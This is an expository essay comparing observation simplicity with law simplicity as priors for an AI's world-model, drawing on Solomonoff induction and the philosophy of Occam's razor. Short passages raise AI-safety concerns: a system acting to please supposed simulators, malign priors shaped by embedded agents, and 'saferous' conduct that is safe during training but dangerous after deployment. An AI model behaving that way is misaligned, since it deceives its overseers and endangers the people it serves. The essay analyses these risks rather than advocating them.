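# Which Kind of Simplicity an AI's World-Model Should Prefer: Observations or Physical Laws

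## The question and the ideas it rests on

Inductive inference is reasoning from what one has observed to what one has not, such as from past weather to tomorrow's, or from a table of planetary sightings to a planet's next position. Logic alone cannot justify this step, because any finite record fits many incompatible accounts of how it will continue. The usual advice, called Occam's razor after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is to prefer the simplest account that fits.

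Since the 1960s, Occam's razor has had a mathematical form that measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of a computer program, with shorter programs counting as simpler. This form does not specify what the program must produce. It could be the learner's own observations, or it could be the physical world around the learner, without the learner's position in that world. The two measures often agree, but when they don't, a learner using one can reach conclusions about its surroundings that a learner using the other would dismiss.

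*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) sidesteps disputes about human perception by considering a robot with a video camera. The camera's signal is digitized, and an on-board computer appends the data to a file that grows for as long as the robot runs. Everything the robot learns about the world comes from this growing string of zeros and ones, which is its *observation stream*. Its *world-model* is the collection of hypotheses it uses to explain the stream so far and predict future bits.

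Treating all learning as the prediction of a string loses little generality. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that even a task such as sorting pictures into classes can be expressed this way. The string lists pictures, each followed by its label, and ends with an unlabelled picture. Predicting the next item in the string then amounts to classifying that picture.

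### Prior, likelihood and Bayes' rule

Each hypothesis in the world-model has a probability, which is a degree of belief. Two people can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same hypothesis. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, Fred draws 50 white balls and 20 black ones from an urn, while Scott draws 30 white and 40 black from the same urn. Each is right to base his estimate of the mixture on his own draws, so their estimates differ.

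A hypothesis's *prior* is its probability before any observation. Its *likelihood* is the probability it gives to the observations that then arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products over all hypotheses so that the results add up to one. The result for each hypothesis is its *posterior*.

Suppose the robot faces a lamp, and its camera records one bit a second, 1 for light and 0 for dark. One hypothesis is that the lamp alternates, starting dark. Another is that it flickers at random, so each bit is a fair coin toss. The robot strongly favours the random hypothesis at first, and then the camera records 0101.

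| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 0101 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating lamp | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Random lamp | 0.9 | 1/16 | 0.05625 | 0.36 |

After four bits, the robot favors the hypothesis it had considered less likely. To predict the fifth, it averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, which gives darkness a probability of 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82.

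Another hypothesis is that the lamp alternates for four seconds and then stays lit. It also gives 0101 a likelihood of 1, so the four observations leave the ratio between the probabilities of the two hypotheses unchanged, even though they predict different fifth bits. The fifth bit will distinguish them, but the same problem will then arise with a lamp that sticks one second later. Hutter makes the same point about physics: for every model there is another that matches it on all past data and departs from it after some chosen year. Because there is always such an alternative, the forecast always depends on the prior.

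### Why the learner cannot avoid a preference

Giving every possibility the same prior and relying on experience to choose between them fails, though it may seem fairest. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why by simple counting. Its example uses functions that turn each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. A learner knows that an unknown function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and must predict what it turns 0 into.

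Sixteen inputs are still open, each with 19 possible outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. If 0 goes to 0, fifteen inputs remain open, which leaves 19¹⁵ functions, about 15 quintillion. The count is the same if 0 goes to 7 or any other output. A learner with a uniform prior therefore gives each output for 0 a probability of 1/19 both before and after it sees the data, so memorising the three known facts has taught it nothing about the other sixteen inputs.

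Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, because the function that returns its input unchanged fits so neatly. But so does

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

if one keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The added product vanishes at exactly the three observed points, and at 0 the formula gives 9. A standard piece of statistical advice is to choose from a small family of functions, so that a good fit is unlikely to be an accident. It doesn't help here. The neat function belongs to the family ax + b, which has 361 members, and the contrived one belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361. The second family looks rigged, of course. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what makes it look so, and the only available answer is a preference that the reader had already.

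The learner also can't get its preference from experience alone, by noting that neat functions have turned out right before. The same counting applies to whole problems as to single inputs. Among all the ways a series of problems could continue, every possible next problem appears equally often. Ebtekar and colleagues also use a toy model of evolution to show that selection can strengthen an existing bias but can't create one. In the model, each creature in an infinite population is wired to compute one function. The creatures receive one input a day, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. But if the original population contained every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will return a new input correctly on the fourth day.

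Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. Rathmanner and Hutter find the assumption behind them absurd, since it makes a world of random data just as probable as a structured one, and nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next is equally likely to be any colour. They are surely right about how people reason. But a bias towards structured worlds is itself a prior, so they concede that the learner needs one. In *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical survey of the field, Sterkenburg (2026) concludes more generally that every learning method carries restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. The remaining question is which assumptions to make.

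### Programs and their length

Here, a *program* is a finite string of bits that a computer reads as instructions for producing another string. A *universal machine* is a computer that can imitate every other computer. Given a description of another computer and a program for that computer, it produces the same output that computer would. An ordinary laptop would be a universal machine if it had unlimited memory.

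The *program length* of a string, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine output it. In the textbook definition, which *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) uses for agents that are part of a computed environment, the program outputs the string and halts. For prediction, the program may instead keep running after it reproduces the observed string, and its further output is the forecast.

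Compare two strings of forty bits:

0101010101010101010101010101010101010101

1101000101110010011010111000010110010111

"Write 01 twenty times" describes the upper string completely. The lower string has no evident pattern, and the obvious way to describe it is to copy it out. The saving is slight for strings this short, since even a brief instruction takes up some bits. At a million bits, the patterned string needs only a larger number in the same instruction, while a typical record of a million coin tosses needs a program about a million bits long. Patterned strings are also rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits.

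Program length is a broader notion of simplicity than those scientists ordinarily use. A low polynomial degree is a reasonable sign of simplicity in a formula, and it favours the neat function over the contrived one in the example above. But Ebtekar and colleagues note that it fails badly for the rule "round down to the nearest multiple of ten", which takes only a few characters of code. Program length is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on the choice of universal machine. Sterkenburg reports that this is widely seen as a main difficulty for the theory.

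The standard rule for turning program lengths into probabilities halves a program's weight for every extra bit. This matches what would happen if someone wrote programs by tossing a coin, heads for 1 and tails for 0. A given twenty-bit program would come up with probability 1 in 2²⁰, and a given twenty-one-bit program would be half as likely because one more toss would have to land the right way. Lang (2025), in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, bases the whole theory on this picture, assuming that some program computes the world and treating its code as random because we know nothing about which one it is. Long programs must also get less weight on the whole than short ones because each additional bit doubles the number of possible strings, and the probabilities of infinitely many hypotheses can't add up to more than one. Halving keeps the total at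 or below one as long as no complete program is also the beginning of another.

The penalty grows exponentially with length. Ten extra bits, less than two typed characters, divide a hypothesis's prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes in a proposal for a safer kind of AI. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) proves a matching result for probabilities after the data are observed. Given an output, the combined probability of all programs k bits longer than the shortest one that produces it is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ.

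The program for the sticking lamp needs everything in the program for the alternating lamp, plus an instruction to change after the fourth bit. If that instruction takes twelve bits, the alternating lamp starts out 4,096 times as probable, and it is still 4,096 times as probable after 0101 because both versions predict those bits. Evidence can overcome such a handicap. Each bit that a hypothesis correctly predicts with certainty, while a rival gives it even odds, doubles the hypothesis's odds against that rival. A hypothesis twelve bits longer than the random lamp therefore becomes as probable as the random lamp after twelve correct predictions.

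Weighting every program that outputs the observation stream in this way gives the *Solomonoff prior*, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. It is unclear whether simplicity is what makes this prior good. Its predictions eventually converge on the right ones whenever a computable process generates the data, but Sterkenburg argues that this guarantee depends only on giving every such process some positive weight. Many other priors would therefore predict as well in the long run, though they would differ in how much error they accumulate first. On the usual logarithmic measure of error, a predictor that averages over hypotheses loses at most twelve bits more than a hypothesis with a prior of 1 in 4,096, and at most one bit more than a hypothesis with a prior of a half. The prior therefore affects which worlds the learner understands quickly, which matters for a robot because it has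 to act long before its predictions converge.

### Two things to measure

*Observation simplicity* is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the robot's camera file, regardless of how the program works. It might simulate a universe, find the robot in it and read off what reaches the camera. It might use a compact statistical description of moving images without modeling a world, or, at worst, contain a verbatim copy of the file. If it simulates a universe, its length includes the directions for finding the robot. As Lang puts it, a hypothesis for an observer who sees only part of a universe describes both the universe and the observer's location in space and time.

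*Law simplicity* is the length of the shortest description of the world's laws and starting conditions, from which the robot, its camera and everything else follow. This is closer to what physicists mean when they call a theory elegant. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics and gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. A single photograph from the robot's camera could easily take up more. Testing such a hypothesis against the file also requires a *bridge rule*, which identifies the physical events that are the robot's observations. Law simplicity does not count the information needed to locate the observer in the world.

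Hutter splits a hypothesis into a program q, which generates the universe, and a program s, which extracts the observer's data from it. He recommends choosing the pair with the smallest combined length, which is observation simplicity applied to hypotheses that contain a world. Law simplicity counts only the length of q. The two measures therefore differ by the length of s, much of which may be *location cost*, the bits needed to pick out the observer.

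Suppose the robot's camera records the positions of the planets. In an Earth-centred model, q describes the sky roughly as the camera records it, so s can be short. A Sun-centred model has a simpler q, but its s must convert the planets' orbits into the view from a moving Earth. If both models fitted the records perfectly, the Sun-centred one would have the smaller combined length only if it saved more bits in q than it added in s. Law simplicity measures only q, so it would favour the Sun-centred model however small the saving. In the historical case the choice of measure hardly matters, since the Sun-centred model was also more accurate. The choice matters much more when very short laws generate an enormous world and the robot is a tiny part of it.

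The choice could matter for the safety of capable AI systems because it affects what such a system believes about its sensors and its situation. A camera file could come from a real room, from a recording that someone plays into the lens, or from a computation that someone in another world is running. The measures can rank these explanations differently, and a system that took the last one seriously might act to please whoever it supposed was running the computation. Some researchers also worry about *malign priors*, which give substantial weight to hypotheses containing agents who shape the learner's predictions for their own ends. The implications of even the better-studied measure are unclear. Wei Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists among its puzzles what the theory implies about whether we live in a universe that runs on physics without a creator, and about the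 argument that we are living in a simulation.

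## What philosophers and scientists mean by a simple theory

People praised simple theories for centuries before anyone measured simplicity by program length, and they did not all mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry distinguishes elegance, which depends on how few and how short a theory's basic principles are, from parsimony, which depends on how much must exist for the theory to be true. Parsimony can apply to kinds of things or to individual things. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Notes to Simplicity*, blaming twelve rabbits for a damaged lawn assumes many individuals but only one kind. Statisticians usually count a theory's adjustable parameters instead, which are the constants its users can set to fit the data best.

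### Neptune and the very large universe

In the early 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers could alter the law of gravity, perhaps by letting it weaken a little faster at great distances, or they could keep the law and suppose that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Adding a planet was more elegant because it kept the laws short, and it introduced no new kind of thing, since planets were already known. But it did introduce another individual object and seven adjustable parameters (a mass and the six numbers that fix an orbit), whereas an altered law might have needed only one new parameter. Counting individuals or parameters therefore favoured altering the law.

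In 1846, astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's law predicted, so Le Verrier later proposed another planet, even nearer the Sun. Nobody ever found it. Adding a planet had reconciled Uranus's orbit with Newton's law, but Einstein explained Mercury's in 1915 by replacing the law.

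Suppose two theories agree about everything telescopes can reach, but in the first the galaxies stop just out of sight, while in the second space continues far beyond that and contains ever more galaxies of the familiar sort. The second theory is less simple only if we count individual objects. It has the same kinds of things as the first and needs no extra parameters. Its laws may well be shorter, because the first theory needs an additional clause to specify where the galaxies stop.

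Many philosophers give no weight to how many individuals a theory posits. David Lewis, who held that all possible worlds are as real as ours, accepted parsimony about kinds but recognised "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. Daniel Nolan has defended quantitative parsimony with a case from physics. In the 1930s, physicists found that a form of radioactive decay left half a unit of spin unaccounted for, and they supposed that one unseen particle, the neutrino, carried it away. Ten particles with a twentieth of a unit each would have explained the missing spin equally well. Nolan prefers one particle because it helps explain why no experiment had ever found a twentieth of a unit missing. His argument depends on the particles adding up to an observed effect. Distant galaxies don't add up to anything we observe,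 so it is hard to see how the argument could extend to them.

Jonathan Schaffer proposes a compromise, which he calls the Laser, that counts fundamental entities against a theory's simplicity but not anything made out of them. By this rule, a huge universe makes a theory less simple if the universe's particles are fundamental, but not if the cosmos as a whole is, as Schaffer believes.

Someone who does count individuals must still decide what to conclude about the unneeded ones. In *Ockham's Razors* (2015), the philosopher of science Elliott Sober distinguishes a razor of denial, under which we should believe that they don't exist, from a razor of silence, under which we should take no view. Velasco (2018), reviewing the book, objects that taking no view can also be a mistake. Velasco has no direct evidence that there is an ant within 100 feet of his front door, but is almost certain of it,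 because ants are common there. Galaxies beyond the reach of telescopes look like a similar case, provided our best theories of the visible ones also apply to them.

### Why flexible theories lose probability

One argument for preferring simple theories doesn't assume that nature is simple. A flexible theory is compatible with many outcomes, so it can't give a high probability to each of them. *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* illustrates this with three dice, which have 6, 12 and 60 sides. The probability of rolling a 5 is 1/6, 1/12 or 1/60, depending on the die. If an unidentified die comes up 5, the roll therefore favours the six-sided die over the sixty-sided one by ten to one.

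The same thing happens with adjustable parameters. Suppose that a physical constant is a whole number from 1 to 100. Theory A fixes it at 37, theory B leaves it open with all 100 values equally likely, and the two theories have equal priors. A measurement then gives 37. Any other result would have refuted A, but this one has probability 1 under A and 1/100 under B. By Bayes' rule, A is now 100 times as probable as B, which is an advantage of about 6.6 bits in units of program length.

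A less precise instrument would have shown only that the constant lies between 36 and 40. B's likelihood would have been 5/100, and A would have led by 20 to 1. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection*, a teaching text for physicists, calls the ratio of the range the data allow to the range allowed beforehand, here 5/100, an Ockham factor. The penalty does not grow with further measurements, because once B's users know that the constant is 37, they predict everything that A's users predict.

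Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, discuss the view that this is an "automatic" razor because it works without priors that favour simple theories. They add that it is not fully automatic, since the result depends on how one models the more complex theory's effect on the data. With 1,000 equally likely values for the constant, A would have won by 1,000 to 1.

A also needed a reasonably high prior. If somebody invents A after seeing the measurement, they had no more reason beforehand to single out 37 than any of the other 99 values. A's prior should then be about a hundredth of B's, which cancels A's advantage.

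The statistician Harold Jeffreys also wanted simpler laws to have higher priors. For a law written as a differential equation, he suggested a prior of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the sum of the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. Like the Solomonoff prior, this halves with each added unit of complexity. Karl Popper pointed out that the idea can't work for families of equations, because every straight line is also a parabola with a coefficient of zero on its squared term. The true law therefore can't be more likely to be a line than a parabola.

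One can repair the proposal by excluding lines from the parabolas. But Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, finds it implausible that the coefficient of the squared term is more likely to be exactly zero than anything else. He compares this to expecting a dart dropped on a mile-long line to land exactly at its beginning. Popper's objection doesn't apply to a prior over individual programs, because the programs are separate hypotheses rather than families that contain one another, but we would still need the reason Sober demands for favouring the simple ones.

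### Predicting new data

Scientists often care more about how well a theory predicts than whether it is exactly true. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a theorem that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973 to argue that the aim of accurate prediction justifies preferring theories with fewer parameters.

Suppose that someone heats a sealed pot of gas and takes noisy readings of its temperature and pressure. The family of straight lines, y = a + bx, has two adjustable parameters, and the family of parabolas, y = a + bx + cx², has three. The best parabola always fits the readings at least as well as the best line does, but part of the improvement may come from following the noise, which will be different next time. Measure fit by log L, the natural logarithm of the probability that a family's best curve gives to the data. In large samples, each unneeded parameter raises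 the fit to the old data by half a unit on average and lowers the fit to new data by half a unit. Akaike's criterion corrects for the whole gap:

estimated predictive accuracy of a family = log L − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. If log L is −50 for the best line and −49.4 for the best parabola, the scores are −52 and −52.4, and the line wins. If the parabola reached −48.5, its score would be −51.5 and it would win.

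The Bayesian information criterion instead subtracts k × log(n)/2, where n is the number of data points. With 100 readings, each parameter lowers the score by 2.3 instead of 1, and the line scores higher than even the better parabola, −54.6 to −55.4. Sober explains that Akaike's criterion estimates how well the best curve in a family will predict, while the Bayesian one estimates how well the family's curves fit the present data on average. How much weight to give simplicity therefore depends on what one wants from a theory.

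Forster and Sober noticed a loophole in their own argument. One can take the single best parabola, with its three constants already filled in, and present it as a family with one member. It then has no adjustable parameters and a score of −48.5, which beats everything else. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* proposes comparing only models that one has a positive reason to consider, independently of the current data. This is sensible, and the theory that fixed a constant at 37 lacked such a reason when somebody invented it after the measurement. Neither penalty works unless someone has first chosen the candidates on other grounds.

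There are also doubts about how widely the argument applies. Belot (2016), in *Sober as a Judge*, questions whether one can defend parsimony by appealing to criteria that behave well as the amount of data grows without limit. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham’s razor losing its edge?* (2025), reconsider science's preference for simple models after a run of successes with very complex ones.

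### Justification case by case

Sober does not think parsimony has a single justification. According to Steel's (2016) review of *Ockham's Razors*, Sober's book holds that parsimony is valuable only as a means to higher likelihood or better predictions, and that whether it provides either depends on assumptions about the case at hand.

Sober's favourite kind of example is a shared cause. Al and Beth are sitting in a seminar room above a lake, and both find themselves thinking that there is a boat with a red sail outside. They may be looking at the same object or at two different ones, and a single object is the simpler explanation. Suppose that one object in ten on the lake is a red-sailed boat, that each student recognises such a boat 90% of the time, and that each mistakes something else for one 5% of the time. If they are looking at the same object, the probability that both have the thought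 is

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.05² ≈ 0.083.

If they are looking at different objects, it is

(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.018.

The simpler explanation, that both students saw the same object, has a likelihood about 4.6 times as high. But if each student picks an object at random, they will rarely pick the same one when there are many. The simpler explanation is still the more probable one with five objects on the lake, but not with six. These results depend on facts about eyesight and lakes, not on whether nature is simple.

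Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, still holds that scientists use the razor in different but related ways, and that its plausible uses usually rest on empirical assumptions. He has also argued that good reasons for choosing the simpler of two theories when they make different predictions do not apply when they make the same predictions. This restriction matters for theories about unseen galaxies and for philosophy, where rival theories often agree on every observation. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, asks what entitles philosophers to rely on simplicity, and Michael Huemer has argued that scientists' reasons for relying on it do not carry over to philosophy.

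Steel admires the book but complains that it too quickly dismisses Kevin Kelly's defense of the razor, which relies on its efficiency in finding the truth rather than on probabilities. Someone who starts by assuming that a particle doesn't exist will change their mind at most once, if an experiment detects it. Someone who believes in the particle until a million experiments have failed to detect it may have to change their mind twice, first giving up the belief and then returning to it when a later experiment succeeds. Critics have asked why fewer changes of mind should matter to anyone who wants to predict only the next experiment, which is a fair question for a learner that has to act now.

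### Laws as the best summary of a world

David Lewis used simplicity for another purpose, to define what a law of nature is. There are many ways to organise a complete record of everything that happens in a world into axioms. A list of every event leaves nothing out but is enormously long, while the single axiom "something exists" is short but leaves out almost everything. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), Lewis built on a suggestion by Frank Ramsey and proposed that the laws are the generalisations in the true system with the best balance of simplicity and strength. Strength is how much of the record follows from the axioms.

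The proposal needs a vocabulary for writing the axioms, and Nelson Goodman's puzzle shows how much the choice of vocabulary matters. In Sober's version, an object is *grue* at a time if it is green and the time is before 2050, or if it is blue and the time is after 2050. An object is *bleen* if it is blue before 2050 or green afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for every emerald after 2050.

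Whether the grue hypothesis has more words or changes than the green one depends on the language used to state it. In English it is more complicated, because it involves a change of colour at an arbitrary date. But for a speaker brought up on "grue" and "bleen", emeralds that stay green are grue until 2050 and bleen afterwards, so the green hypothesis needs the date. The lamp that alternates for four seconds and then stays lit is the same puzzle on a shorter timescale. Measuring simplicity by program length leaves a similar difficulty, because the length depends on the choice of universal machine.

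Lewis pointed out in 1983 that the problem was even worse for an account of laws. Let F be a predicate that applies to exactly the things in worlds where the complete record holds. "Everything is F" is then a very short axiom that implies the whole record. No system could be simpler or stronger, so every regularity in the world becomes a law. Lewis responded by allowing only words for *natural* properties, such as mass and charge, which mark real similarities between things. This rules out F and "grue", but it makes a system's simplicity depend on which properties are natural, and no experiment can check that directly. Bas van Fraassen objected that scientists could find the simplest and strongest theory in their own vocabulary and never learn whether it was the right vocabulary.

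"All emeralds are green" has the same probability however one words it, so Goodman's trick of changing the vocabulary doesn't affect the Bayesian penalty on flexible theories. But the penalty doesn't help us choose between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", because the evidence so far is equally likely under both hypotheses.

### Laws, data or neither

The penalty on flexible theories comes closest to supporting observation simplicity. It depends on the probability a hypothesis assigns to the learner's own data, and a set of laws assigns no probability to a robot's camera file until a bridge rule connects the laws to the file. Suppose the laws produce 100 places where the robot could be, the robot considers them equally likely, and only one would yield the file it has. The likelihood is then 1/100, just as if the place were an adjustable parameter. A hypothesis that specifies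 the right place avoids this loss, but if nothing singled out that place beforehand, the hypothesis's prior should be lower by the same factor, so the loss is about 6.6 bits either way.

Observation simplicity needs a prior against long programs as well as the penalty. A program that contains a verbatim copy of the file gives the file a likelihood of 1 and incurs no penalty, so only the prior counts against it.

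Akaike's criterion also concerns data, but it doesn't support either measure in general. It counts only adjustable parameters, so a formula that fills a thousand pages has a count of zero if all its constants are fixed. It also assumes that new data will come from the same source as the old, which a robot unsure of its situation can't take for granted.

Sober's view leads to the same answer. We can find out how often two people look at the same boat, but we have no sample of universes from which to learn how often laws are short. This is a good reason to doubt any claim that experience has settled the matter, but it doesn't help a learner that must start with some prior.

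In Lewis's account, the best system of laws in effect compresses a world's whole history, whereas observation simplicity is about compressing one observer's record of it. But Lewis is explaining what laws are. He doesn't show that worlds with short laws are more probable, so his account gives a learner no reason to favor them.

Richard Swinburne holds that simpler theories are more probable because simplicity is evidence for truth, which he takes to be an ultimate principle known without experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that such a defence can be hard to distinguish from no defence. Even if Swinburne is right, the principle seems to apply to both short laws and short descriptions of the data, and it gives a learner no way to choose between them when they conflict.

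## Simplicity measured over the observations

Solomonoff's proposal became a complete mathematical theory of observation simplicity, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. The theory assigns a probability to every possible camera file, and these probabilities determine the robot's forecast of each new bit.

### The prior and its forecasts

The theory uses a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, without ever erasing anything. Suppose that coin tosses supply the program. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, writes it as a sum:

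M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits. The sum includes every program that makes the machine produce output beginning with x, except those with a shorter beginning that already does so. Without this exception, the sum would count the same program again for every string of unused bits added to its end.

The forecast for the next bit b compares the prior of the longer string xb with the prior of x:

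M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

Some programs write x and then nothing more, so the forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, divide by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x), so the forecasts add up to one.

Suppose the camera has recorded 001001. On some machine, a ten-bit program writes 001 over and over, and a thirteen-bit program writes 001 twice and then only ones. Both fit the record, but the shorter program writes 0 next and the longer one writes 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so if these were the only two programs, the robot would expect a 0 with probability 8/9.

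There is always at least one more program, however, because a universal machine can copy the rest of its input to its output. If the copy instruction takes five bits, the program that copies 001001 is eleven bits long. This is how the prior allows for randomness, since random bits after the copy instruction produce random output. In the table, one unit of weight is 2⁻¹³.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Weight on 0 next | Weight on 1 next |
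|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 001 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 001 twice, then ones | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy the input | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 13 | 10 | 3 |

The robot now expects a 0 with probability 10/13, or 0.77. If a 0 arrives, the repeating program has 80% of the remaining weight. If a 1 arrives, the repeating program is ruled out, and the copying program has twice the weight of the switching program. Another 1 would make their weights equal. The real prior works the same way with infinitely many programs, and it covers loaded coins and other statistical processes as well as fixed patterns.

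### What the convergence bound promises

Suppose a program of k bits generates the robot's whole stream. The program contributes 2⁻ᵏ to the stream's prior probability under M, however long the stream gets, so that probability never falls below 2⁻ᵏ. It is also the product of the probabilities the robot gave to each bit that arrived. Each time the robot gives the true bit a probability of only a half, the product halves, so this can happen at most k times.

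If the error at each step is the probability that the robot failed to give to the true bit, then, as Bauwens and Kuznetsov state the classical result,

sum of all errors ≤ k ln 2 + a constant ≈ 0.69k + a constant.

Whenever the robot gives the wrong bit the higher probability, its error is at least a half, so it makes at most about 1.4k such mistakes, the figure in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A similar bound holds for random processes, where the robot should learn the true probabilities of the bits. The squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones have an expected sum of at most about 0.35k, again plus a constant.

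These are strong results. Hutter's more optimistic guess for the length of the laws of physics is 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits. Suppose, for illustration, that the world is deterministic, that its starting conditions are simple, and that locating the robot and reading its camera takes another 16,000 bits. The robot would make at most about 45,000 mistakes, however long it ran.

The bound doesn't limit when the errors happen. Suppose the camera has recorded a million zeros. A program that writes a million zeros and then ones must encode the number of zeros, which can take about twenty bits, so the robot will give a 1 a probability of very roughly one in a million. If a 1 comes next, the robot's prediction is almost completely wrong, but the bound still holds. That bit might show whether a bridge will bear the robot's weight, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the robot will predict it correctly.

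The classical bound also covers the whole stream, even when only part of it matters. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a learner that sees film files, each followed by a label for colour or black and white. The labelling rule is simple but the films are not, so k, the length of a program for both, is large. They prove that if the films are unfavourable, the errors on the labels alone can add up to more than any fixed limit, even when every label is 0. The total grows extremely slowly, and the squares of the errors have a finite sum, so the learner's forecasts of the labels still improve towards certainty. For a rule that runs within a fixed time limit, the bound on the sum of squares grows roughly as the cube of the rule's program length. The learner will therefore learn a simple rule in a complicated world, but the classical bound is a poor guide to how many labels it will get wrong first.

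### The problem of privilege

The Solomonoff prior treats the robot as a *Cartesian agent*, one that stands outside the world and connects to it only through inputs and outputs. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate. A program in the sum only has to produce the robot's input.

Measuring simplicity over the observations gives an agent's input a special status. For example, the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, sets the strength of the electromagnetic force and so affects the structure of every atom. Suppose a robot considers the hypothesis that physics is just as we believe, except that this constant will immediately double if every pixel in one of the robot's camera frames ever has the same colour. No physicist would take this seriously. Some AI alignment researchers argue that a Cartesian agent with the Solomonoff prior would find such hypotheses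 unreasonably probable, and they call this the *problem of privilege*.

The hypothesis takes few extra bits to specify because a program that simulates physics and outputs the camera file already stores the fine-structure constant as a number and the current frame as a list of numbers. The extra clause only has to compare each entry in the list with the first and, if they all match, double the constant. Suppose this takes 40 bits.

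Fundamental physics has no pixels or cameras. Stating the same condition in terms of particles and fields would require specifying where in the universe the robot is, which of its atoms make up the sensor, and how the charge in each part of the sensor becomes a colour. Suppose, again for illustration, that this takes 10,000 bits. A program for the camera file already contains this information, because it needs a bridge rule to get from the simulated physics to the robot's observations. The clause can therefore use the bridge rule's output without specifying any of this again. If the clause were added to the laws themselves, it would need about 10,040 bits.

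If an identical robot is in the next room, either robot's camera could be the one that affects physics, and nothing in physics favours one over the other. But each robot needs extra bits to refer to the other's camera. If it needs 25 extra bits, each robot considers its own camera about 34 million times as likely as the other's to control the fine-structure constant.

Ordinary experience does little to correct this, for the same reason that 0101 could not count against the sticking lamp. After a billion frames with at least two colours in each, the program with the clause still has 2⁻⁴⁰ times the weight of the program without it. A single uniform frame would decide between them, and the robot might get one by pointing its camera at a very bright lamp. But that would test only this one condition. Other clauses could apply when a frame is its own mirror image or spells out a certain word, and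 the robot can't rule out any of them until it sees such a frame.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in AI safety, modelled on Goodman's "grue". They call a response "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout an AI system's training, the same examples could teach it to be saferous just as easily as safe. The difference would appear only after the system was in use.

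One can reply that the extra clause still counts against the doubling hypothesis. A clause of 40 bits leaves the hypothesis with about a trillionth of the weight of ordinary physics. The convergence bound also limits the total error that all hypotheses of this kind can cause the robot, no matter how many conditions it meets. This seems right as a defence of the robot's forecasts.

It doesn't explain why two identical robots should each consider their own camera special, and it is less reassuring for a robot that acts on its beliefs. Doubling the constant would disrupt the chemistry of everything, so a robot that weighs probabilities by what is at stake might avoid uniform surfaces just in case. It would then never get the evidence that could correct it. The figure of 40 bits also depends on the machine. If the machine had a built-in instruction for checking whether a list is uniform, the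 clause might take only 10 bits, and the hypothesis would have about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. Some researchers have instead proposed placing the prior on physical worlds, so that the clause's full length in physical terms counts against the hypothesis.

### Which machine, and can anyone run it?

The *invariance theorem* is the usual defence of program length against the charge that it is arbitrary. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs using an interpreter, a fixed program that translates between them. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, a string's shortest program on the first machine is at most 500 bits longer than its shortest program on the other, which hardly matters for a stream of a billion bits.

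Sterkenburg points out that if we fix a string, such as the one a robot has observed so far, and then choose two machines, the difference between their program lengths for that string can be arbitrarily large. A machine with "grue" among its basic instructions will give the grue hypothesis a shorter program than the green one, and a robot that uses this machine will expect the emeralds to turn blue.

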